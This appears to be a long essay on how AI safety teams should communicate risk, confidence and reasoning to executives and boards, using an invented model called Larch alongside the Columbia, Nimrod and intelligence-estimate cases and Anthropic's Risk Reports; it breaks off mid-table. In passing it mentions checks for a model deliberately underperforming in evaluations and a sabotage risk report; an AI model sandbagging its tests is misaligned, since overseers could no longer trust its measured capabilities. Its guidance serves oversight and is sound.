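> Larch showed no dangerous cyber capability in the safety team's evaluation. It scored 0% on our network attack test, even with all safeguards switched off. This result is in line with the previous model's and gives us confidence that Larch remains below our capability threshold. Our safeguards provide further protection. The evaluation has some limitations, which the appendix covers in full, and significant advances in elicitation could change the results. We will continue to monitor this closely. Overall cyber risk is low, and we see no obstacle to release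 on 16 March.

The strong memo:

> **We recommend limiting Larch's release for ten days because we have barely tested its hacking skills.** We need your decision by 12 March on whether to release it to everyone on 16 March, as planned, or only to our 200 vetted business customers, as we recommend. Everyone else would get it on 26 March if further tests go well. We think Larch probably can't take over a small company's network by itself, but our confidence is low. With safeguards off, it failed in all 40 runs, though in six it stole an administrator's password before getting stuck. Its true success rate on this test could still be as high as 7%, and better elicitation could raise it. We spent two days on elicitation, compared with nine for the previous model, and ran out of time to test Larch with a skilled hacker or try to break the safeguards. If we release to everyone on 16 March, users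 may find a method we missed. If we release only to vetted customers, the main remaining risk is stolen accounts. Holding back the whole release would avoid both risks for ten days but break two contracts. Dana Okafor, who ran the tests, would hold back the whole release because of the stolen passwords. The other three testers support our recommendation. We will support full release if Larch fails another 100 runs after eight more days of elicitation and outside testers can't get past the safeguards. If it takes over the network even once, we will treat it as having crossed the threshold.

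The weak memo's title, like the Columbia slide's, offers reassurance that the evidence doesn't support. The strong memo's title gives the team's advice and the reason for it, so an executive who reads nothing else still knows what the team wants. In the strong memo, the team then asks for a decision by a specific date, while the weak memo only mentions the release date in its last line.

"Scored 0%" becomes "failed in all 40 runs", which is just as short and includes the sample size. The 7% comes from the same calculation as the earlier figures for ten failed attempts. "Rigorous" becomes "two days", and the comparison with nine days helps an executive who doesn't know how long elicitation usually takes. The new version also mentions the stolen passwords. They don't affect the score, because the test counts only full takeovers, but they suggest that Larch got fairly close.

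The weak memo also cites the safeguards as extra protection. But the testers had switched them off, so the 40 runs provide no evidence about whether they work. The strong memo says that nobody has tried to break the safeguards. It names two gaps and explains that the team ran out of time, rather than saying "Some limitations apply", which would be true of any test.

The executive gets three choices and the main drawback of each, instead of "overall cyber risk is low". They also learn that the person who ran the tests wants to be more cautious than her colleagues do. A real team should ask dissenters before naming them, since some people will speak up only if the memo doesn't name them.

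The final change replaces "continue to monitor" with results that would lead to a particular action. It also commits the team to supporting the release after eight more days and 100 more failures, provided the safeguards hold. An executive might well object that a safety team can always ask for more time, and this commitment answers that objection.

### What the board version should show

Because directors oversee many decisions, their version of the report should cover trends, overruled advice, overdue fixes and near misses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found problems in all four areas at NASA.

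NASA's main problem database included foam strikes on the shuttle's heat protection only if managers had declared them "anomalies", which hid the full trend. The shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy it and kill the crew, and more than 36% of these waivers had gone ten years without review. After foam hit a booster rocket on an earlier flight, managers approved the next launch by repeating old assessments. When that flight went well, nobody raised the strike at the readiness review for Columbia. NASA also overruled advice to get images of the damaged shuttle.

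A board paper from the same invented company might include this paragraph:

> We have made four release decisions in the past year, after 20, 14, 9 and 2 days of elicitation respectively. The chief executive followed our advice on three of them. The exception was in March, when we advised limiting Larch to vetted customers for ten days and the chief executive released it to everyone because a competitor had launched that week. Of the eleven fixes we promised after earlier tests, four are overdue, the oldest by seven months. In February our misuse filter was off for nine hours. We found no sign that anyone took advantage, but we learned of the outage only when a customer told us.

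The paragraph contains no test scores. Larch's two days of elicitation could have been a one-off, but the four figures suggest that the company is steadily giving its testers less time. A director can ask why without understanding hacking. Releasing Larch to everyone may have been reasonable, and the board can now ask the chief executive to defend that choice.

How a team displays these figures affects what directors notice. Many organisations use green, yellow and red labels. Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, objects that such labels tend to remove the numbers, and recommends showing the evidence first and the coloured judgement separately. He also warns that weekly snapshots give too much weight to the latest figure. For example, four green labels in a row would have hidden the fall from 20 days to 2.

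The team needs to record more near misses than it describes to directors. Delaney and colleagues recommend logging any concerning behaviour by a model during internal use, even if it caused no harm, to catch early warnings. A board can't read hundreds of entries, so the report can show how the total is changing and describe only the worst few.

Delaney and colleagues also suggest a timetable for reporting to regulators, which would suit a board too. A company would send an update within 14 days if something undermines its earlier case for safety, and otherwise report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

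### How to shorten a report without losing the caveats

The strong Larch memo is more than twice as long as the weak one, and a chief executive may get several memos like it in a day, so people will shorten it. The Columbia investigators found that information tends to get "rolled-up" as it rises through an organisation, and that weak warnings sometimes disappear.

Writing more doesn't solve this. The crucial fact was already on the Columbia slide, below many less important ones. Cheek thought that government staff often write too much because they feel there must be something wrong with a short document.

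One solution is to write in layers. Ralph Roe, who led the safety centre that NASA created after the accident, said that slides are good for briefings as long as a full technical report backs them up, and that writing the full report makes the work more rigorous. William A. Wood proposed a method in a comment on Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science* (2005). The writer puts the message in one sentence, which becomes the title, and justifies it in one paragraph. They then circle every phrase in that paragraph that needs explaining and explain each one in the body of the report. Anything in the body that needs more explanation goes in an appendix. Readers who stop at any point have already seen the most important material.

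This works only if the writer ranks the material correctly. Boeing's engineers put the size of the foam last, perhaps because they considered it a technical qualification. A safety team could make the same mistake with "two days of elicitation". To avoid it, the team can ask of each caveat whether the executive might decide differently without it. If so, the caveat belongs in the same sentence as the claim it limits, as in "Larch failed in all 40 runs after only two days of elicitation". If the claim and caveat were in separate sentences, someone in a hurry might keep the first and delete the second.

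The team should also write the shortest version of the report itself, before someone less familiar with the tests does. If the chief executive has time for only one sentence about Larch, it could be, "It failed every test, but we tried for only two days, so please limit the release until we finish."

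## How should risk and confidence be expressed?

The staff who wrote the strong Larch memo think the model "probably can't" take over a small company's network. The executive has to guess whether they mean 60% or 95%. In March 1951, US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility" that year, and discovered how far apart such guesses can be.

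A few days later, as Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who had helped approve the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose team had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest of something in between.

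The phrase had let board members approve the same sentence while holding different judgements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do the same with "low risk", and neither its members nor the chief executive would notice. A simple precaution is for each member to write down a numerical estimate before the discussion starts. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) suggest this to climate scientists in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

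### Two official scales

Kent drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Many of his colleagues ignored or laughed at it, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary. US intelligence agencies now have one in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a different scale.

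| Directive 203 | Probability | IPCC | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

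The same word can mean different probabilities on the Directive 203 and IPCC scales. A 60% chance is "likely" under Directive 203 but "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's scale. The IPCC's bands also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas Directive 203's bands overlap only at their endpoints.

Directive 203 treats "probably" as another word for "likely". By that standard, the Larch memo's "probably can't" leaves a 20% to 45% chance that the model can take over the network. Kent wanted readers to make this conversion themselves. He reminded them that analysts who called an event unlikely still saw about a one in four chance of it.

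Neither scale works well for catastrophes. Directive 203 has no term for a chance below 1%. The IPCC has one, but it covers both one in a hundred and one in a million. If the harm would kill ten thousand people, the expected number of deaths is 100 at the first probability and 0.01 at the second.

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

Likelihood describes how probable an event is, and confidence describes how well supported a judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone handed a bent coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and a few tosses could change their mind.

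ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily remember only "high" or only "unlikely". Analysts must also explain what their confidence rests on. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed pre-war 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes among past estimates that used confidence language without explaining it.

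The strong Larch memo breaks ODNI's rule by putting a likelihood (Larch "probably can't" take over a network) and a confidence level ("our confidence is low") in the same sentence. The team can follow the rule and still keep the caveat next to its claim by giving the reason for its doubt in the same sentence as the likelihood, and the confidence level in the next: "After only two days of elicitation, we think there is about a 30% chance that Larch can take over a small company's network. Our confidence in this figure is low."

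The IPCC rates confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues stress that these levels are not probabilities. When experts agree but the evidence is thin, a report can say "limited evidence, high agreement". That would have been a fair description of Anthropic's case in February 2026, which rested mainly on its survey of 16 employees. A board that reads only "high agreement" may not realise how little evidence there is.

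### How readers interpret the words

An official scale for probability terms helps only if readers use it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors meant. Some volunteers saw only the probability terms, some could also look up the IPCC's scale, and the rest saw a range of numbers beside each term.

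Without numbers in the text, 53% of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range. Printing the numbers beside the words cut this to 41%. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely", which the IPCC defines as above 90%, meant less than 70%. The errors were worse for "very unlikely", defined as below 10%. The median reader put it at 33% without numbers and 17% with them. Some of the sentences contained double negatives, such as "very unlikely that hot extremes … will not continue", which may have confused people. But *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, also found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. This later survey had simpler aims and covered 24 countries and 17 languages. It drew almost 11,000 valid responses, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of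 uncertainty in the IPCC reports*.

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with Directive 203. They showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked for the lowest and highest probability each author might have meant. They then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one.

| What readers had | Average overlap with Directive 203 |
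|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| A link to the scale | 39% |
| Numbers that appeared when they pointed at the word | 40% |
| Numbers in brackets after the word | 66% |

Only 47% of the people given a link opened it, so a safety team that defines "low risk" in an appendix should expect many busy executives to miss the definition. The team should instead print the numerical range every time it uses the term. Numbers may even be enough without the term. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, with or without words, worked better than words alone.

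Two phrases can also suggest the same probability but make readers think about different outcomes. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 481 people in Britain to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the flood was "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it would not happen. When there was "a small possibility" of it, only 20% did, although readers took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 20%. So "it is unlikely that Larch will help an attacker" invites an executive to think of reasons not to worry, while "there is a small chance, about 5%, that Larch will help an attacker" draws attention to how it might. The choice of phrase may not affect how worried people are, though. In another of the experiments, on global warming, people were about equally concerned whichever phrase they read.

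Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. A safety team that reports risk in numbers therefore needs to state its recommendation separately, or the executive may miss it.

Most of these volunteers were members of the public reading single sentences about climate or foreign affairs. Directors who receive the same kind of report every quarter may learn what its authors mean by "unlikely". But experience alone did not help Kent's board, which had already produced more than two dozen estimates together.

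### Colour-coded risk matrices

Many organisations express risk with a colour-coded grid. Staff rate each risk's probability and severity as low, medium or high, and the two ratings together determine its colour. Typically, red risks need action first and green ones can wait.

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Yellow | Red | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
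| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Yellow |

Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices, which grade risks by probability and severity, can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a company measures both probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into thirds. A data theft with a probability of 0.32 and a severity of 0.65 has low probability and medium severity, so it is green. A service outage with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.34 is medium on both scales, so it is yellow. But multiplying probability by severity gives an expected harm of 0.21 for the theft and only 0.12 for the outage. An executive who deals with yellow risks before green ones would start with the outage, the smaller problem.

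Risks of very different sizes can also share a colour. A theft with a severity of 0.34 and a probability of 0.01 would be green too, though its expected harm is about one-sixtieth of the first theft's. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the most severe risks are also the least likely, which is how most people picture the risks from advanced AI. The severity scale also has a top category, so an event that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million may both count as "high".

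A defender of matrices could reply that no safety team can tell a probability of 0.32 from 0.35, so the reversal depends on precision that nobody has. A grid is also quick to read, and filling one in gets people from different departments to discuss the same list of risks. An organisation may also want to choose colours that give severe harms more weight than simple multiplication does. Cox advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind the colours, rather than banning them.

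These points justify using a matrix to decide which of forty risks a committee should discuss first, but not to decide whether to release a model, because the colours hide the estimates that the chief executive most needs to question. A team that does send its leaders a matrix should print the estimated range for each risk beside its colour.

### Scoring an adviser's forecasts

Numbers also let leaders check later how good the advice was. Nobody could have proved the 1951 estimate wrong, because a "serious possibility" is consistent with both an attack and no attack. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed a way to score numerical forecasts in 1950. In its usual form today, the Brier score is the average of

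(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

Suppose two advisers each forecast, for five model releases, whether outsiders will break the model's safeguards within a month of release. Outsiders do so for one of the five.

| Forecast each time | Score for each of the four months without a break | Score for the month with a break | Average |
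|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.18 |

The adviser who said 20% scored better than the one who said 5%, who gained a little from each month without a break but lost more when the break came. Advisers can expect their best score when they report what they believe, so they have no incentive to exaggerate or understate the risk. Five forecasts are too few to judge anyone, though. Even if the real chance was 20% each month, there was about a one in three chance of no breaks in all five, and the adviser who said 5% would then have scored better.

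This method fails for rare catastrophes. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their scores after a year without a disaster differ by about a millionth. Even if the more worried adviser is right, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. If one does happen, the score comes too late to be useful. A warning can also change the outcome by leading a company to add safeguards, and then nobody finds out what would have happened without them.

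Safety teams can instead forecast events that bear on the larger risk and whose outcomes will soon be known. For Larch, they could estimate the chance that another 100 runs will include a full takeover, that outside testers will get past the safeguards within 30 days, or that the next model will cross the threshold by the end of the year. Once a few dozen forecasts have been scored for accuracy, the board could see the results. Good scores would not prove that the team is right about catastrophes, which may depend on things that none of these events test. But if outsiders keep breaking the safeguards sooner than the team forecast, directors have reason to doubt its reassurances about worse events.

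### Should anyone put a number on catastrophic risk?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38%. The estimates still differed by a factor of eight after the two groups had months to discuss their reasons.

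The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such figures are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so their figures are guesses that look like measurements. One of Kent's colleagues similarly accused him of giving language "a bogus precision".

But a team that avoids numbers is still guessing, and its readers can't tell what the guess is. In 2025, OpenAI said that o3 was "on the cusp" of helping beginners make biological threats, which could mean that it expected this within weeks or within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low", which is also vague. Neither official scale has "very low" as a likelihood, and the IPCC uses the phrase for confidence. For a harm that could kill thousands, one director might read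 "very low" as one in fifty and another as one in a million. They could both approve the release, as Kent's colleagues all approved the same sentence.

People in an organisation can get used to numerical probabilities. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that added figures such as "very unlikely (1/10)" to its reports from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because they worried that readers would think the figures had been calculated, but they came to accept the practice. But the unit was forecasting political and military events, and such forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

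Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest being only as precise as the evidence allows, rather than choosing between a single figure and a vague word. If scientists know only the direction of a change, they report that. If they know roughly how large it is, they give an order of magnitude. They give a range or a probability only when they have grounds for one.

A safety team can often reach a range by splitting a risk into steps. The Larch team might make these estimates for the coming year:

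| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group gets Larch without its safeguards | 5% | 30% |
| If so, Larch lets the group take over a network it could not have taken over otherwise | 2% | 20% |
| If so, the takeover causes severe harm | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying the low estimates gives 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the high ones gives about 1 in 170. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Even a range this wide lets the executive see that the team can't rule out a risk of more than 1 in 200, which "very low" would have hidden. The estimates also show where more work would help. If further testing brought the high estimate for the second step down from 20% to 4%, the top of the range would fall to about 1 in 800. Unlike these risk estimates, the 7% in the Larch memo is an upper limit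 on the model's success rate in one test.

Very low risk estimates deserve less trust than high ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding how a system works. A team that claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 is also claiming that it has almost certainly not overlooked another route to harm, which is hard to believe about a new kind of model.

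Sometimes even a wide range would be made up. Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible" in these cases, without modifiers such as "serious" or "remotely". Leaders would then know that nobody could give odds, and they would make contingency plans. He wrote that this was hard in practice because officials would insist on a figure and threaten to get it from someone who knew less. His office once gave in and produced tables about how another country might divide up nuclear material that it did not yet have. The office printed across the tables in red that nobody should use the figures without the accompanying warnings, in case someone separated the two.

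## How can a leader check the reasoning behind the advice?

A chief executive who reads that there is a 30% chance Larch can take over a small company's network knows what the safety team believes, but not whether that belief is justified. Few leaders have the time or training to rerun the tests. They can still check how the team got from its evidence to its conclusion, if the team wrote down its reasoning.

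### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a guide to what he called reasoning transparency. He wanted readers of an analysis to be able to work out how far it should change their minds. To do that, they need to know the author's research methods, shortcuts and biases, and how sure the author is of each claim. Many scientific papers give little idea of how confident their authors are in particular claims, and some cite an entire book without a page number.

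Muehlhauser's three main recommendations are that authors open with a summary linking each conclusion to the section that supports it, show which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. He admits that he hasn't always done this. His report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials had played the largest role in his conclusion, so a reader who found a flaw in one of the other studies would not have known how little it mattered.

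The advice about kinds of support is the least familiar part, and probably the most useful to a safety team. Muehlhauser lists 18 kinds, including careful examination of studies the author is qualified to judge, a quick skim of studies the author isn't qualified to judge, expert opinion the author can't assess, and a vague impression from conversations. He marks one of his own claims "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and says that some of his cost estimates come from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In safety advice, "the safeguards are hard to break" might rest on a month of attacks by hired specialists or on an engineer's remark in a meeting, and an executive can't tell which unless the team tells them.

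Authors can also separate what they are sure of from what they suspect. Muehlhauser quotes an Open Philanthropy analysis that put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". A reader who distrusts the 10% can still plan around the 1%. Muehlhauser also told readers that he began a report on consciousness already holding its four main assumptions, and he warned that his greater confidence in them afterward might be confirmation bias. A safety team that expected a model to pass should also say so in its report.

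All this takes time. One review by the charity evaluator GiveWell has 125 endnotes, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go that far. Even an author who describes weak evidence honestly can draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a frank tone may lead readers to trust the author more than the evidence justifies.

### One sentence of advice, before and after

The company that built Larch might tell its chief executive:

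> Our evaluations indicate that Larch does not give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons.

A version that follows Muehlhauser's advice is much longer:

> We think there is about an 85% chance that Larch is no more helpful than a search engine to beginners planning a known biological weapon. We rely mainly on our own trial, in which 40 beginners wrote plans using either Larch or a search engine, and two biologists graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. Larch's low score on a multiple-choice test hardly affected our view. We assume, based on what an outside virologist told us, that people who can't plan the work can't do it either. Nobody on our team is qualified to judge whether she is right. Before we started, we expected Larch to pass.

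An executive who doubted the short version would probably ask for a bigger trial. The long version shows that the assumption about planning has the weakest support, so a bigger trial might be a waste of money. A second virologist could comment on that assumption within a day. The executive may also decide that 85% isn't good enough when the subject is biological weapons. They couldn't have decided that from the short version, which used the word "indicate" instead of a percentage.

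No team can write every sentence this way. It should save the effort for the few claims that the decision depends on.

### Criteria fixed before the test

A candid explanation can still be one that the team thought of after seeing the results. Suppose the beginners who used Larch score 8 points out of 100 higher than the others, with a 95% interval from 1 to 15. A team that wants to release Larch will notice that 8 points is a small gap, and a more worried team will notice that Larch helped. Both may be sincere. To prevent this argument, the team can write a note before the trial and give it to someone outside the team, such as the company secretary:

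> We are writing this on 20 February, before the trial. We will treat Larch as below the biology threshold only if the whole 95% interval for the gap between the two groups lies under 10 points. After release, we will reopen this judgement if any outside biologist gets a workable plan from Larch. Helen Marsh will decide whether that has happened.

Under this rule, Larch does not pass because the interval extends to 15. The rule also prevents the team from passing Larch based on a tiny trial, since fewer participants would widen the interval. The last two sentences state what evidence would change the team's conclusion and who has to act on it.

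In October 2024, Anthropic moved away from evaluations specified in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough from the threshold. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. These are good reasons not to choose a test a year ahead, but a team can still write down the pass mark a week before it runs the test.

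Thresholds can change as well. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August Anthropic judged that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. On this account the models might have crossed the old threshold, and a director should ask whether they would have, even though the new wording may well describe the danger better.

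Companies have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed a threshold when doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's earlier policy created this incentive, and GovAI explains that the company gave it as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

A written threshold at least gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' investigation, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed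 the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her and gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. That range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said it will publish its own analysis.

### Safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case sets out the reasoning for a whole decision. Its authors start with a top claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. The argument explains why the top claim follows from the smaller ones. A small safety case for Larch might look like this:

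- **Larch cannot give beginners serious help with a known biological weapon.**
  - **Coverage:** Our trial included every stage at which beginners need help. *Evidence: three outside biologists listed the stages.*
  - **Result:** Larch did not help at any of those stages. *Evidence: the trial with 40 beginners.*
  - **Elicitation:** We saw the best that Larch can do. *Evidence: six days of work on prompts and tools, and checks for deliberate underperformance.*
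  - **Stability:** Customers can't make Larch more capable. *Evidence: they can't retrain it, and it runs only on our servers.*

The argument is that a model can't seriously help beginners if, even at its best, it gives no help at any stage where they need it, and if no outsider can improve it.

A director who knows no biology can ask of each claim on the list, "If this were false, would the top claim still stand?" Here the answer is no every time, so the whole case is weaker than any one part of it. Suppose the team is 95% sure of coverage, result and stability, but only 70% sure of elicitation. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that this argument for the top claim fails, which is different from a 40% chance that Larch is dangerous, since the top claim could be true for some other reason.

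The same calculation can help a leader decide what to do next. If more elicitation raised the team's confidence in that claim from 70% to 90%, overall confidence would rise to 77%. Raising confidence in coverage from 95% to 99% would bring it only to about 63%.

In other safety cases, some claims back each other up. A company might argue that criminals can't misuse a model because a filter blocks dangerous requests and staff review the conversations that the filter flags. If each measure independently misses one attempt in ten, one attempt in a hundred gets past both. But if a single fault can switch off both, the second measure adds much less protection. A leader without technical knowledge can also ask, "What one failure would disable both of these?"

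These questions help only with the claims the authors included. In the best-known failure of a safety case, the authors did list the hazard that mattered, but hardly anyone looked at it.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The duct ran through a compartment that fuel could leak into, and this danger had existed for decades.

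The Nimrod had a safety case, which should have revealed the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They set out to document its safety when they should have been looking for ways it could catch fire, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

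BAE's staff left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. At a 2004 meeting to hand over the results, they gave the ministry the impression that they had finished and did not reveal how many hazards remained. The ministry's team had left the project to a fairly junior manager, and it accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports at all. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated the risk of a fire from the duct as "tolerable".

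So three organisations had approved the safety case without properly checking it, each with some reason to think that another had checked it. The same could have happened when a board sees signatures from a safety team, an advisory group and an outside reviewer, so the board should ask each of them what they read and what they tried to disprove.

Thirty years of flying was some evidence of safety, but weaker than people thought, because engineers had extended the hot-air system and added mid-air refuelling after the aircraft entered service, and its parts were ageing. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave considered a missed warning. AI companies can make the same mistake with their own record. Releasing ten models without a disaster gives a company some evidence about those ten, but less about an eleventh that can do things they couldn't.

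### Are safety cases worth keeping?

Haddon-Cave thought so. He proposed calling safety cases "risk cases" to remind authors what to look for, and he wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written with the help of the people who operate the equipment. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had described similar problems a year before the review, in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008). He wrote about authors who set out to excuse a design that nobody intends to change, and documents that sit on a shelf after approval. Both men thought the method was sound but was being used badly.

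Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more sceptical in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, so it would be better to ask them to show how it could be unsafe. She also complained that there was little evidence about whether safety cases prevent accidents.

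In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two advocates of safety cases, address bias. They want the people writing a safety case to search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and to record and answer each one. This would meet much of Leveson's objection if the writers searched hard, but the people at BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ had no wish to find a problem. A chief executive can make the search more serious by giving it to a separate group with its own time and budget. Directors should assume that nobody looked for defeaters if a safety case reaches the board with no recorded objections.

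Leveson's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. But an AI company has to give its leaders some argument for going ahead, and they can question a list of claims more easily than a page of prose that ends in "low risk".

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a company should ideally have a safety case before it continues a frontier training run. Such a safety case has a problem that the Nimrod's did not, because the model changes during the run. A claim that the model cannot do something may be true when the chief executive approves the next stage but false two weeks later.

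The safety case therefore has to rely more on containment and monitoring than on the model's lack of ability, and it needs to expire. It could expire when the company saves the next checkpoint, for example, or when a test score passes a preset limit. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the run at that point. Delays to a large training run are expensive, so the staff who write the safety case will feel pressure to finish it and restart the run, which can reduce the case to a formality.

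Until OpenAI publishes its framework for these documents, outsiders can't tell what one would have to contain, or who could reject it.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

Anthropic's Risk Reports are an ongoing test of whether a company will set out its reasoning for others to challenge. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

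Anthropic's policy requires each report to explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and to give test results and other evidence for each model it covers. The report must also describe the safeguards and how well they work. It then uses this information to estimate the risk that remains from each threat and the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that overall risk. It must also review earlier promises, including cases where the company's safeguards departed from what the last report described. If Anthropic believes a model poses significant risk, it has to say so even when competitors' models add just as much risk.

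For the most dangerous abilities, the policy recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, though it doesn't require a tree of claims. Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should be the final judges. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these industry-wide recommendations on its own.

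Outside review is compulsory only when two conditions hold. The report must cover a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version must leave out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the second condition holds. GovAI calls the conditions narrow and says that in the meantime Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The Next Web reported that by mid-August the Trust had not used its own power to request a review.

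When a review takes place, the reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They may publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

Anthropic has gone beyond these minimum requirements. It published its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) with two reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR, and said it largely agreed with both. In 2026, METR reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. It criticized the survey of 16 employees and also went through the argument claim by claim, much as a director might with a safety case.

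| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
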